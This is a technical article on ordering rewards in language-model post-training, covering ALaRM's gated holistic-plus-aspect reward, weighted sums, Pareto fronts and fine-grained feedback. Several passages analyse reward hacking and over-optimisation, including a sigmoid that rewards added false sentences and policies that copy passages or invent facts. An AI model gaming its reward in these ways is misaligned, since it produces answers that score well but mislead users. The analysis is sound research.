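# Hierarchical and sequential reward training for language models: a general reward first, specific rewards after

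## How language models are trained on rewards, and what it means to order them

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Developers then change how it behaves in a stage called post-training, much of which is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a scoring system gives each one a rating, called the reward, and a training algorithm makes the high-rated responses more likely. In the simplest arrangement, the reward is one number for the overall quality of a response. But developers usually care about several qualities, such as accuracy, grammar, safety or length, and have to decide how to combine the separate scores. They can add the scores up, or they can put them in an order, so that a specific quality such as factual accuracy counts only once general quality is good enough, or only once an earlier period of training is over. Such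 ordered arrangements are usually called hierarchical or sequential reward training.

The language model being trained is called the *policy*. It assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Training on rewards means changing those probabilities.

### From comparisons to a score

Most reward training starts from comparisons, because people's relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for later work. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. The dataset covered 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

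The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into numbers. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%.

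A *reward model* is a network that estimates these scores. Developers usually take a language model, swap its output layer for a small one that returns a single number, and train it to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the response the judge chose and $y_r$ the one the judge rejected. The loss is close to zero when the network scores the chosen response well above the rejected one, and large when it scores the rejected one much higher.

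Only gaps between scores mean anything here. Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the preference probabilities where they were, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out, and Rafailov and colleagues show that one may even add a different constant for each prompt. So comparison data cannot settle whether a score of 0.6 on one prompt is as good as a score of 0.6 on another. Anyone who wants to apply a fixed cut-off has to pin down the scale by some further convention. (The InstructGPT team shifted its scores so that responses written by its own labellers averaged zero, which fixes the overall level but does nothing about differences between prompts.)

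The scores are also noisy because the labels are noisy. InstructGPT's training labellers had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions, but they agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, which the team considered quite high for the task.

### Reward minus a penalty

With a reward model in hand, the obvious plan is to push the policy towards the highest scores it can reach. This goes wrong because the reward model is an approximation, reliable mainly on text like the text it learned from. A policy under enough pressure finds responses that score well and read badly. *Over-optimisation* is training that keeps raising a reward score after real quality has stopped rising. The standard defence is to subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began:

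$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

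This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta} = Z\pi^*$ into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the solution.

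The best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$. If the reference policy finds two responses equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the best policy makes the higher-reward response 2.7 times as likely as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$. If the reward is a sum of several scores, each score multiplies the odds by its own factor.

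$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a real language model. Practical algorithms therefore approach the optimum indirectly, and the literature on ordered rewards mostly uses three of them.

*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) is the original algorithm for this work. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a value model predicts at each token (a word or piece of a word) how much reward is still to come. Comparing the reward with the prediction gives the *advantage*, which is how much better the response scored than expected. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. It reuses each batch of responses for several updates, and a clipping rule keeps those updates modest by leaving a token out of the update once its probability has moved by more than a set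 fraction in the direction its advantage favours. PPO includes the KL penalty in the reward at each token. The procedure needs a lot of memory because it keeps four models loaded: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the value model (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*).

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the value model. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, 64 in the original experiments, and the group's own average serves as the expectation:

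$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token of response $i$ receives the same advantage, and the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss. Under GRPO, the advantage depends on how far a response's score is from the group's mean, measured in the group's standard deviations. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 therefore become advantages of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do scores of 10, 20 and 30. If all the responses score the same, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward signal. Later recipes have changed parts of this method. Wang and colleagues report that OLMo 3, a fully open model, was trained without the KL term or the division by the standard deviation, while Mistral's Magistral was trained without the KL term and with the standard deviation taken over a whole batch.

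*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for the optimum so that it expresses the reward in terms of the policy, $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the troublesome $Z(x)$ cancels, which leaves a loss that anyone can compute:

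$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Minimising this loss raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, with the largest updates on pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. The policy learns from a fixed set of pairs and generates no responses during training. This basic form has no separate score on which to set a threshold, so a developer who wants to order several qualities has to do it through the choice of pairs or successive training runs.

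### One overall score, or one for each quality

A *holistic reward* is one score for the overall quality of a response. An *aspect-specific reward* scores one quality, such as factuality, grammar or length. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, illustrate the difference with a question about whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The sample answer has two sentences. The first incorrectly states that water takes longer to boil at high altitudes, and the second correctly states that it boils at a lower temperature there. A holistic reward model gives the whole answer −0.35. Aspect-specific models give both sentences +0.3 for relevance, but for factuality they give the first −0.5 and the second +0.5. They also give the whole answer +0.3 for completeness.

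From the −0.35, the training algorithm can tell that something is wrong, but not what or where. Researchers call a holistic reward *sparse* because a single number, given at the end of the text, has to guide the training of every token in it. In a long answer with one false sentence, the correct sentences are penalized along with the false one.

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of sparse rewards on its own. They trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic text, once with a toxicity classifier's score for the whole output and once with the change in that score after each sentence. The worst of four outputs averaged 0.130 for toxicity with the single score and 0.081 with the sentence-by-sentence one, compared with 0.192 before training. Both versions rewarded only low toxicity, so the gain came from placing the reward more precisely rather than from having several rewards. However, the outputs were at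 most 48 tokens long, and the toxicity classifier supplied both the reward and the test.

Preference labels are also noisy, because annotators struggle to say which of two long answers is better overall when each contains a mixture of faults. Wu and colleagues found that their annotators agreed more often about each specific kind of error than about which answer they preferred, and attributed this to the more concrete definitions. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ALARM*, add that people apply different, unstated standards. For example, one reader wants a concise summary and another a comprehensive one, or one wants a literary translation and another a technical one. A holistic reward model has to average over these standards.

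Aspect-specific scores are noisy too. Lai and colleagues reused the three reward models from the boiling-water work and report accuracies of 77.8% at spotting sentences with factual errors and 69.6% at spotting irrelevant or repetitive passages. Reward models judge narrower questions somewhat more accurately, but a training method that relies on their scores still inherits many mistakes.

### Three ways to put rewards in order

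*Flat reward training* applies the same reward to every response throughout training. This reward can be a single score or a *weighted sum*, in which developers multiply several rewards by fixed weights and add the results. Ordered training gives one reward, the *primary* reward, priority over the others, which are called *auxiliary* rewards. "Priority" can mean three different things.

A *gate* works response by response. It lets the auxiliary reward count only for responses on which the primary reward reaches a threshold $\tau$:

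$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_{\text{primary}}(x,y) & \text{if } r_{\text{primary}}(x,y) < \tau \\ r_{\text{primary}}(x,y) + r_{\text{auxiliary}}(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

ALaRM (Lai et al., 2024) works this way, with a holistic reward as the primary one. At any point in training, some responses pass the gate and others fail, and the proportion that passes tends to rise as the policy improves.

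A *strict priority*, or *lexicographic order*, lets a lower objective matter only among options that satisfy the higher ones. The name comes from dictionaries, which sort words by their first letter and use the next letter only to separate words that tie. A gate is looser than this, because above the threshold the two rewards add up and can still trade off against each other. Three imaginary responses, with a threshold of 0.5 on general quality, show how far the rules can diverge:

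| Response | General quality | Factuality | Plain sum | Gate | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | **1.3** | 0.4 | fails |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | **first** |
| C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | **1.2** | second |

The plain sum ranks A first, since A's factuality score makes up for its poor general quality. The gate withholds A's factuality score and ranks C first, because general quality still adds reward above the threshold. Strict priority also rules out A, but it then compares B and C on factuality alone and ranks B first.

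*Stages* order rewards over training time. A stage is a period of training with its own set of active rewards, and a change of stage affects all responses at once, regardless of their quality. General rewards can come before or after specific ones. In Tülu 3, an open recipe that Lambert describes, tuning on general preferences comes before a short run of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 was trained in the opposite order. Its first round of reinforcement learning used only rule-based rewards on reasoning tasks, and its last stage added preference rewards for helpfulness and safety. Wang and colleagues interpret this as waiting until the model's reasoning skills were solid enough to withstand the change.

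Suppose a first stage reaches the exact optimum for reward $r_1$ with penalty $\beta_1$, and a second stage takes the resulting policy as its new reference and reaches the optimum for $r_2$ with penalty $\beta_2$. The formula for the optimum then gives a final policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r_1/\beta_1 + r_2/\beta_2)$. The order of the stages makes no difference, and a single run on a weighted sum of the rewards would give the same policy. If the second stage instead measures its penalty from the original model, the optimum does not depend on $r_1$, and the policy retains any effect of $r_1$ only because training stopped early. Real training does stop early, and a network uses the same parameters to answer every prompt, so the order can matter in practice. But the case for stages has to rest on such departures from the ideal. *Forgetting*, the loss during later training of behaviour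 learned in an earlier stage, also depends on them, at least when each stage uses the previous stage's policy as its reference.

### Splitting a single score

"Hierarchical reward" can also mean dividing one holistic score among the parts of a response, as in *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, July 2026). Their method replaces each sentence with variants and estimates how much the sentence matters from the changes in the reward model's score. A bargaining formula converts these estimates into shares of the original score, and a small network divides each sentence's share among its tokens. The shares add up to the original score, and the reward model is unchanged. Chen and colleagues divide the score by sentence first because people judge text by its claims and sentences, and they argue that splitting a noisy score directly into tokens can amplify the noise. Their method assigns credit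 within a response for a single objective, while ordering rewards determines which of several objectives should count and when, so a developer could in principle do both.

Hierarchical reinforcement learning, an older field, breaks a long and difficult task into simpler sub-tasks, which helps when reward for the whole task is rare. Inspired by this approach, Lai and colleagues give the policy two sub-tasks, first getting a response to a generally good level and then refining it.

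## A general reward first, a specific reward above a threshold: ALaRM

Lai and colleagues at Fudan University published ALaRM in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2024. They present it as the first framework to arrange holistic and aspect-specific rewards hierarchically in training from human feedback. They were motivated by the noise in holistic rewards, which they attribute to the limits of human supervision on complicated tasks.

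Lai and colleagues illustrate this with a map of possible policies, in which a "superior area" contains the policies that best match human preferences. A noisy holistic reward moves the policy roughly towards this area but is too inaccurate to bring it inside. So they add an aspect reward, which is narrower and more accurate, and apply it only to responses whose general quality is already high. Training still mostly follows the holistic reward, and they write that the aspect reward will "gently turn the steering wheel" where the holistic one is not enough.

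This argument assumes that noise does more damage near the superior area than far from it. Simple arithmetic supports the assumption. If a scorer's error on each response follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, it ranks a pair correctly 99.8% of the time when one response is truly 2 points better than the other, but only 61% of the time when the true gap is 0.2. Bad and good responses are far apart, so even a poor scorer can separate them, while two good responses are usually close together. However, Lai and colleagues do not measure whether their holistic reward becomes less reliable among good responses.

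Lai and colleagues give two reasons not to add up the aspect rewards from the start. Aspects can conflict with one another, and once a developer has added up their rewards, nobody can tell which one caused a change in the total. The second problem applies to ALaRM as well, because it also adds its rewards above the threshold. ALaRM limits the problem mainly by using very few rewards, in practice one holistic and one aspect-specific.

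### Choosing the second reward

The developer begins with a list of candidate aspects, which do not have to be scored by trained reward models. Lai and colleagues tried the method on two tasks. In long-form question answering, the policy reads Wikipedia passages and writes an answer to an ambiguous question. The candidates were relevance, factuality, completeness and length. The reward models in the boiling-water example scored the first three, and length is a count of tokens. For translation from Spanish into English, the candidates all came from publicly available software. LanguageTool flags grammar errors word by word, Lingua estimates how likely a text is to be in a given language, and Textstat measures how hard a text is to read.

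ALaRM then checks each candidate against the holistic reward, without new human labels. The starting policy responds to every training prompt twice, once by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and once by sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability. The candidate's *inconsistency* is the percentage of pairs in which the holistic and aspect scores rank the two responses differently, leaving out pairs with tied holistic scores. ALaRM keeps the candidate with the lowest inconsistency.

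The reward models for factuality and relevance score sentences or parts of sentences, so a total would depend on how many of these a response contains. Lai and colleagues instead compared the share of correct sentences, which they call the *factuality rate*. It disagreed with the holistic reward clearly less often than the other three candidates did. In translation, grammar did best in this comparison.

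ALaRM calls the winning aspect reward a "copilot" for the holistic reward and discards the other candidates to avoid training the policy toward conflicting goals. But the test has a weakness, because an aspect reward that agreed with the holistic reward on every pair would never change a ranking and so would add little. A second score is most useful where the first is wrong, and the inconsistency figure can't be used to tell which score is wrong when the two disagree.

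The test also covers responses of every quality, whereas the aspect reward will later apply only to the better ones. Two rewards may both rank a garbled sample below a clean greedy answer but rank two clean answers differently, and most comparisons above the threshold are between clean answers. When Lai and colleagues trained a policy with each candidate reward in turn, their GPT-3.5 judge rated relevance marginally above factuality, although factuality had won the selection test.

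### The gate and its settings

Once the developer has chosen an aspect, training runs as ordinary PPO except for the step that turns scores into a reward. The policy writes a complete response, and UltraRM-13B, a general-purpose reward model with 13 billion parameters, gives it a holistic score. Lai and colleagues used UltraRM as it was, without adapting it to either task. The gate then takes this form:

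$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} w\,z(x,y) & \text{if } z(x,y) < \tau \\ w\,z(x,y) + \sum_i \sigma\big(a_i(x,y)\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $z$ is the normalised holistic score, $w$ is its weight, and $a_i$ is the aspect score of the $i$-th sentence or token. The sigmoid $\sigma$, the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model, turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The starting policy samples responses to the training prompts, and UltraRM scores them. The developer then normalises each later score by subtracting the mean of these initial scores and dividing by their standard deviation. A $z$ of 0.6 means 0.6 standard deviations above the starting policy's average score. The threshold therefore has a definite meaning across the whole dataset, but not for each prompt. Comparison data don't determine each prompt's baseline score, so nearly all answers to one question might exceed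 the threshold and hardly any answers to another, regardless of their quality.

| Setting | Question answering | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | T5-large, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples | mT5-base, fine-tuned for five epochs |
| Chosen aspect | Factuality, scored by sentence | Grammar, scored by token |
| Aspect score if right / wrong | +0.5 / −0.5 | 0 / −1 |
| The same after the sigmoid | 0.622 / 0.378 | 0.5 / 0.269 |
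| Threshold $\tau$ | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Holistic weight $w$ | 5 | 3 |
| Responses during training | about 30,000 | about 13,000 |

Both thresholds let through about the top 30% of the starting policy's samples. Lai and colleagues found the holistic weights "through trials" and left the aspect weight at 1. They report no runs with other thresholds, so it is unclear how much the results depend on the 30% cutoff.

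### What the sigmoid adds, and what it costs

The sigmoid preserves the order of priority by making every aspect score positive, so any response that passes the threshold receives more reward than any response that fails. Without it, a response could pass, collect negative scores for its errors and end up with less reward than one that failed. The policy would then have a reason to stay just below the threshold.

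The same step has a side effect, shown in the example below. The figures are calculated from the published description, using the question-answering settings. One answer just misses the threshold, with $z = 0.59$. Two others pass it with $z = 0.61$ and contain two correct sentences each, but one has a single wrong sentence and the other has three. The middle column shows the reward under ALaRM. The columns on either side show what the reward would be with no sigmoid, or with one sigmoid applied to the sum of the sentence scores.

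| Answer | No sigmoid | Sigmoid on each sentence (ALaRM) | Sigmoid on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z = 0.59$, fails the gate | 2.95 | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| $z = 0.61$, two right, one wrong | 3.55 | 4.67 | 3.67 |
| $z = 0.61$, two right, three wrong | 2.55 | 5.43 | 3.43 |

Without the sigmoid, the answer with three wrong sentences scores below the answer that failed the gate. Lai and colleagues wanted to avoid this, and their sigmoid lifts both passing answers above the failing one. But it also ranks the answer with three wrong sentences first, because each wrong sentence now adds 0.378 instead of subtracting 0.5. Correcting a wrong sentence raises the reward by only 0.245, so the policy gains more by adding a false sentence than by correcting one. An extra false sentence increases the reward unless it lowers the holistic score by more than about 0.08 standard deviations or pushes the answer back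 below the threshold.

The training command in Lai and colleagues' released code fits this description. It turns on the "hierarchical" reward type and the "sigmoid_shaping" option, and gives factuality a weight of 1 and relevance and completeness weights of 0. The command does not specify how the program combines the sentence scores, so the example relies on the paper for that step, which it describes as adding the rewards.

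ALaRM also uses different measures to select the factuality aspect and to train on it. The selection test used the factuality rate, which is 67% for the answer with one wrong sentence and 40% for the answer with three. The training reward is a sum, which ranks the answer with three wrong sentences higher. So the factuality rate's low inconsistency with the holistic reward does not guarantee that the sum agrees with the holistic reward equally well. Applying the sigmoid to the sum of the sentence scores, as in the last column, would keep the order of priority and rank the two passing answers correctly, but it would give up the separate reward for each sentence, which is much of the reason to use a sentence-level score.

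The policy apparently did not exploit this on any large scale. ALaRM's answers averaged 97.6 tokens, compared with 87.8 after training on the holistic reward alone and 98.5 after training on a plain weighted sum. Their factuality rate was as high as that of the policy trained only on factuality. UltraRM may have given padded answers lower scores. The run was also short, at about eight answers per question, and a longer one could turn out differently.

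The rewards are more lopsided in translation. The grammar score covers every token, and Lai and colleagues apply the sigmoid even to tokens with a score of 0, so each correct token adds 0.5. A translation of 37 tokens, the average length after training, therefore receives 18.5 for grammar if it has no errors, while a holistic score exactly at the threshold contributes 1.5. Each grammar error lowers the reward by only 0.231. Since about 1.2% of tokens contain errors, almost the whole grammar reward is in effect a bonus for passing the threshold and hardly depends on grammar. The results are consistent with this. ALaRM's translations had the highest average holistic score but the same average grammar error rate as those from a model trained on the holistic reward alone. They were also barely longer, at 37.0 tokens against 36.7, presumably because the source sentence largely determines the length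 of a translation.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses a sigmoid to limit over-optimisation of the main reward. It centres the reward on a reference score, then applies the sigmoid. Because the sigmoid flattens out at the top, a policy gains little by pushing an already high score higher. ALaRM leaves its holistic reward unbounded and reshapes only the aspect scores, so its sigmoid does not limit over-optimisation of the holistic reward.

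### One fixed reward, applied response by response

Lai and colleagues write that the policy should tackle its two sub-tasks, general quality and refinement, "sequentially". Both the holistic reward and the combined reward are in use throughout training, with no switch from one to the other. About 30% of the starting policy's samples already pass the threshold, so factuality affects the first updates. At the end of training, a response below the threshold still receives only its holistic reward.

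The sequence is the order in which the rewards apply to a response as it improves. The aspect reward's influence grows or shrinks with the policy's general quality, so a developer does not have to decide when the policy is ready for it, as they would when training in stages.

The scheme amounts to a single nonlinear scalar reward, $R(x,y)$. It depends only on the prompt and the response, whereas in staged training the same response can earn different rewards at different stages. Because $R$ is an ordinary reward function, the exact solution for training with a KL penalty applies unchanged. If the aspect scores of a passing response add up to $b$, the optimum multiplies its odds by an extra factor of $e^{b/\beta}$. A failing response gets no extra factor, however accurate it is. The gate needs no new training algorithm, and any advantage it has over a weighted sum must come from the shape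 of $R$.

### Rewarding two successes in the same response

The shape has an effect that no choice of weights can reproduce. Suppose each response is scored 0 or 1 for general quality and 0 or 1 for factuality. Half of policy P's responses are good but false, (1, 0), and half are poor but true, (0, 1). Half of policy Q's responses are both good and true, (1, 1), and half are neither, (0, 0).

| | Average quality | Average factuality | Average plain sum | Average with a gate on quality |
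|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Policy Q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

A weighted sum gives both policies the same average reward whatever the weights, because that average depends only on the average of each score, and these are identical for P and Q. With a gate on quality, P's true but poor responses earn nothing for being true, while Q's good responses earn both rewards. In this example, the average gated reward equals the average quality plus the proportion of responses that are both good and true. That proportion is zero for P and one half for Q.

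The decision theorist Peter Fishburn studied this pattern in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965). He considered someone choosing between gambles whose outcomes have several attributes. A sum of one function per attribute can represent that person's preferences if they are indifferent between certain pairs of gambles whose attributes have the same separate probabilities but occur in different combinations. P and Q are such a pair. Anyone who prefers Q has preferences that no such sum can represent, even if each score is first transformed separately. The reward needs a term in which the scores interact, and a gate is one way to provide it.

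Multiplying the two scores also separates P from Q, with averages of 0 for P and 0.5 for Q. But a product gives no reward to a good but false response or to a poor but true one. A gate still rewards the good response for its quality, which gives the policy a reward to increase before it can satisfy both criteria at once.

A further condition is that the developer applies the gate to each response before averaging. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) distinguish two procedures in *It's a matter of timescale*. *Expected scalarised returns* combines the scores of each complete trajectory, here a response, and then averages the results. *Scalarised expected returns* averages each score first and then combines the averages. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum, and as *AETDICE* (2026) points out, the problem then reduces to ordinary training on a single reward. For a nonlinear rule,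 the order can change which policy is best. P and Q both average (0.5, 0.5), so a gate on the averages would give them equal rewards, whatever the threshold.

The right order depends on who bears the consequences. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a company that processes large numbers of videos a day and cares about its average power consumption and throughput. A patient who undergoes a treatment only once cares about that one outcome. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) makes the same distinction between many executions of a policy and a single one, and gives a required minimum on each objective as a typical nonlinear rule. A chatbot user is in the patient's position, since another user's true but garbled answer doesn't make up for their own fluent but false one. This supports gating each response on factuality. The case is weaker for an aspect such as length, if the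 developer is concerned with the total cost of running the model.

Applying a nonlinear rule to whole trajectories often complicates reinforcement learning, because the best next action can depend on the rewards so far. Mertens and colleagues handle this by adding the accumulated rewards to the policy's input. A language model does not need this addition, because it conditions each token on all the text so far, and ALaRM computes its holistic score only when the response is complete.

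Mertens and colleagues also describe a third option, applying the nonlinear function at every step and then adding the results. ALaRM mixes this with the per-response approach. Its gate applies to the whole response, but its sigmoid applies to each sentence or token before the addition, so even false sentences add reward. The sigmoid also weakens the preference for joint success. If every response in the example were one sentence long, a passing response would receive 0.622 for a true sentence and 0.378 for a false one. Q's average aspect reward would then exceed P's by 0.12, compared with 0.5 under the simple gate.

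*ARISE* (2026), a more recent method, applies the simple gate almost exactly. It trains a model that can draw on selected skills while solving problems. The model receives 1 for a correct solution and another 1 for using a skill, but the second only if the solution is correct. A plain sum would reward a failed attempt that used a skill as much as a correct solution without one. Under the gate, the failed attempt gets 0, the unaided solution 1, and a correct solution with a skill 2, so the model cannot gain reward by using skills without solving the problem. The primary reward in *ARISE* is also binary, which makes the threshold obvious, whereas ALaRM has to place its threshold on a continuous and noisy scale.

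## The case for adding all rewards together

ALaRM needs a threshold, a test for choosing the auxiliary reward and a reshaping function that keeps the two rewards in order. A weighted sum needs only a weight $w_k$ for each of its $n$ rewards:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, r_k(x,y)$$

Adding the rewards together gives a single score, which PPO and GRPO can use unchanged. The developer can give one quality more influence by raising its weight. Developers can also log each score separately, which answers Lai and colleagues' objection that nobody can tell which reward caused a change in the total. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) reports that most studies of training language models for several objectives reduce the rewards to one number. A fixed weighted sum is the simplest way to do this.

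Adding rewards together still works on current models. In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) trained vision-language models on the unweighted sum of an accuracy score, a length penalty and a format score. They report that their best 3-billion-parameter model improved by an average of 9.5% across mathematical and general benchmarks.

### What weights can reach

The theoretical case for summing rewards depends on the set of achievable average scores being convex, which means it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Suppose policy A averages 0.9 for quality and 0.3 for factuality, while policy B averages 0.5 and 0.8. A third policy that uses A or B with equal probability for each response would average 0.7 and 0.55. Changing the probabilities gives every other point on the segment between A and B, and the same method works for any two policies.

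The *efficient frontier* of this set, also called the Pareto front, consists of the points where no average can be raised without lowering another. When the set is convex, a straight line (or a plane, with three rewards) can touch the frontier at any point without cutting through the set. The slope of that line gives a ratio of weights, and the point it touches maximises the weighted sum with those weights. So every point on the frontier is optimal for some choice of weights. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves this for reinforcement learning in general, and *Panacea* (2024) proves it for language models.

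This argument suits language models well because they already sample their words at random. A mixture of two distributions over responses is also a distribution over responses, and next-token probabilities can express it. The argument still holds with a KL penalty, because a mixture's divergence from the reference policy is never more than the weighted average of its two components' divergences. The average rewards achievable within any limit on divergence therefore also form a convex set.

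In theory, therefore, ranking rewards by priority cannot beat a well-chosen weighted sum if the priority concerns only average rewards. Suppose a developer wants as much factuality as possible while average quality stays at 0.7 or above. The best policy for that goal lies on the frontier, so some weighted sum also leads to it.

In practice, someone has to find suitable weights, and training has to reach the optimum. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) notes that fine-tuning a language model generally can't reach the exact optimum, and that the effect of changing the weights is often hard to predict. For example, a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may try weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and dislike the result. Developers can try many weights, but the resulting policies tend to cover the frontier unevenly, which limits how much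 this helps. *SURF* (2026) aims to correct this bias. However, Kim and colleagues prove that a policy trained for one set of weights is nearly optimal for similar ones, so a developer can cover the range of preferences with a limited number of policies.

A more basic limit is that the argument concerns averages, not single responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers that score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two qualities. Without a KL penalty, no weights make the third answer the best. Choosing between the first two by coin toss gives an average score of (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the third answer on both qualities. But each of those two answers scores 0 on one quality, so a reader who needs an answer that is tolerable on both will never get one from the coin toss. Policies P and Q, which had equal weighted sums, illustrate the same limit.

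### Fine-grained feedback with fixed weights

The boiling-water example comes from Wu and colleagues, who showed early on that a sum of specific rewards could beat a single holistic one. They divided the faults of an answer into three types and trained a separate reward model for each.

| Type of error | Unit that receives a score | Agreement between two annotators | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
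| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence | 83% | 0.3 |
| Wrong or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 92% | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 0.3 |

The first two models give a unit +1 if it has no error and −1 if it has one, while the third gives a continuous score. Each score is multiplied by its weight and assigned to the last token of the unit it applies to. Compared with holistic training, the method therefore uses several rewards instead of one and also gives rewards more often within the text.

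The team selected fifteen crowd workers with a qualification task to supply the labels. They marked the faulty passages in one answer to each question and named the type of error. The same workers also ranked pairs drawn from four answers per question. Each task took about six minutes per question, compared with about 15 minutes for writing a model answer. Both tasks paid about $1.65 per question, so the detailed feedback cost no more than the holistic kind. The detailed labels were also easier to learn from. The reward model for completeness picked the right answer in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 57.2% for the holistic reward model.

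The labelling instructions included a small priority rule, under which workers checked a passage for factual errors only if they had not already marked it as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent.

The summed rewards did better than the holistic reward on all three types of error. On the test questions, 81.6% of sentences passed the factuality model after training on the sum, compared with 78.1% after training on the holistic reward and 74.9% before either kind of training. Training on the holistic reward lowered the pass rate for relevance from 51.3% to 48.2%, while training on the sum left it unchanged. These scores come from the same reward models that guided the training, but human judges reached similar conclusions. They compared 200 pairs of answers for completeness and preferred the sum in 19.5% of cases and the holistic reward in 9.5%, with ties in the rest.

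The margin was smaller when the judges compared overall quality. They preferred the policy trained on the sum in 30.5% of cases and the other policy in 24.5%. If these percentages also refer to 200 pairs, the gap is 61 wins to 49, which could easily arise by chance. Still, the holistic reward model was trained on this kind of overall judgement, so even a tie is evidence for the specific rewards.

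Wu and colleagues also showed how the weights change behaviour by lowering the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 and keeping the other two fixed. Answers grew from 75 tokens to 110 on average, the share of sentences approved for factuality rose from 76.0% to 86.0%, and the share approved for relevance fell from 63.7% to 42.5%. The weights work as controls, but changing any one of them affects every quality. When they removed the relevance reward altogether, the policy copied long stretches of the source passages and its answers reached 179 tokens. Without the factuality reward, it answered directly, ignored the passages and invented facts.

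### Choosing the weights after training

Each new set of weights normally requires a new training run. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, avoid most of these runs by training one copy of the model per reward and then averaging the copies' parameters:

$$\theta = \sum_{k} \lambda_k\, \theta_k, \qquad \sum_k \lambda_k = 1$$

The developer can choose the proportions $\lambda_k$ afterwards, by testing different blends on sample prompts. Blending parameters is not guaranteed to work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues rely on all the copies starting from the same pre-trained model and staying close to it. They test the hypotheses that a blend scores at least as well on each reward as the corresponding average of the copies' scores, and that the blends lie on the efficient frontier.

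They trained LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to summarise texts, with one reward for completeness and another for factuality. They then measured the area between each method's frontier and an ideal point, where lower is better. On news articles, the blends scored 0.367 and a series of weighted-sum runs scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, the blends scored 1.176 and the weighted-sum runs 1.186. Two training runs thus gave roughly the same range of trade-offs as the whole series.

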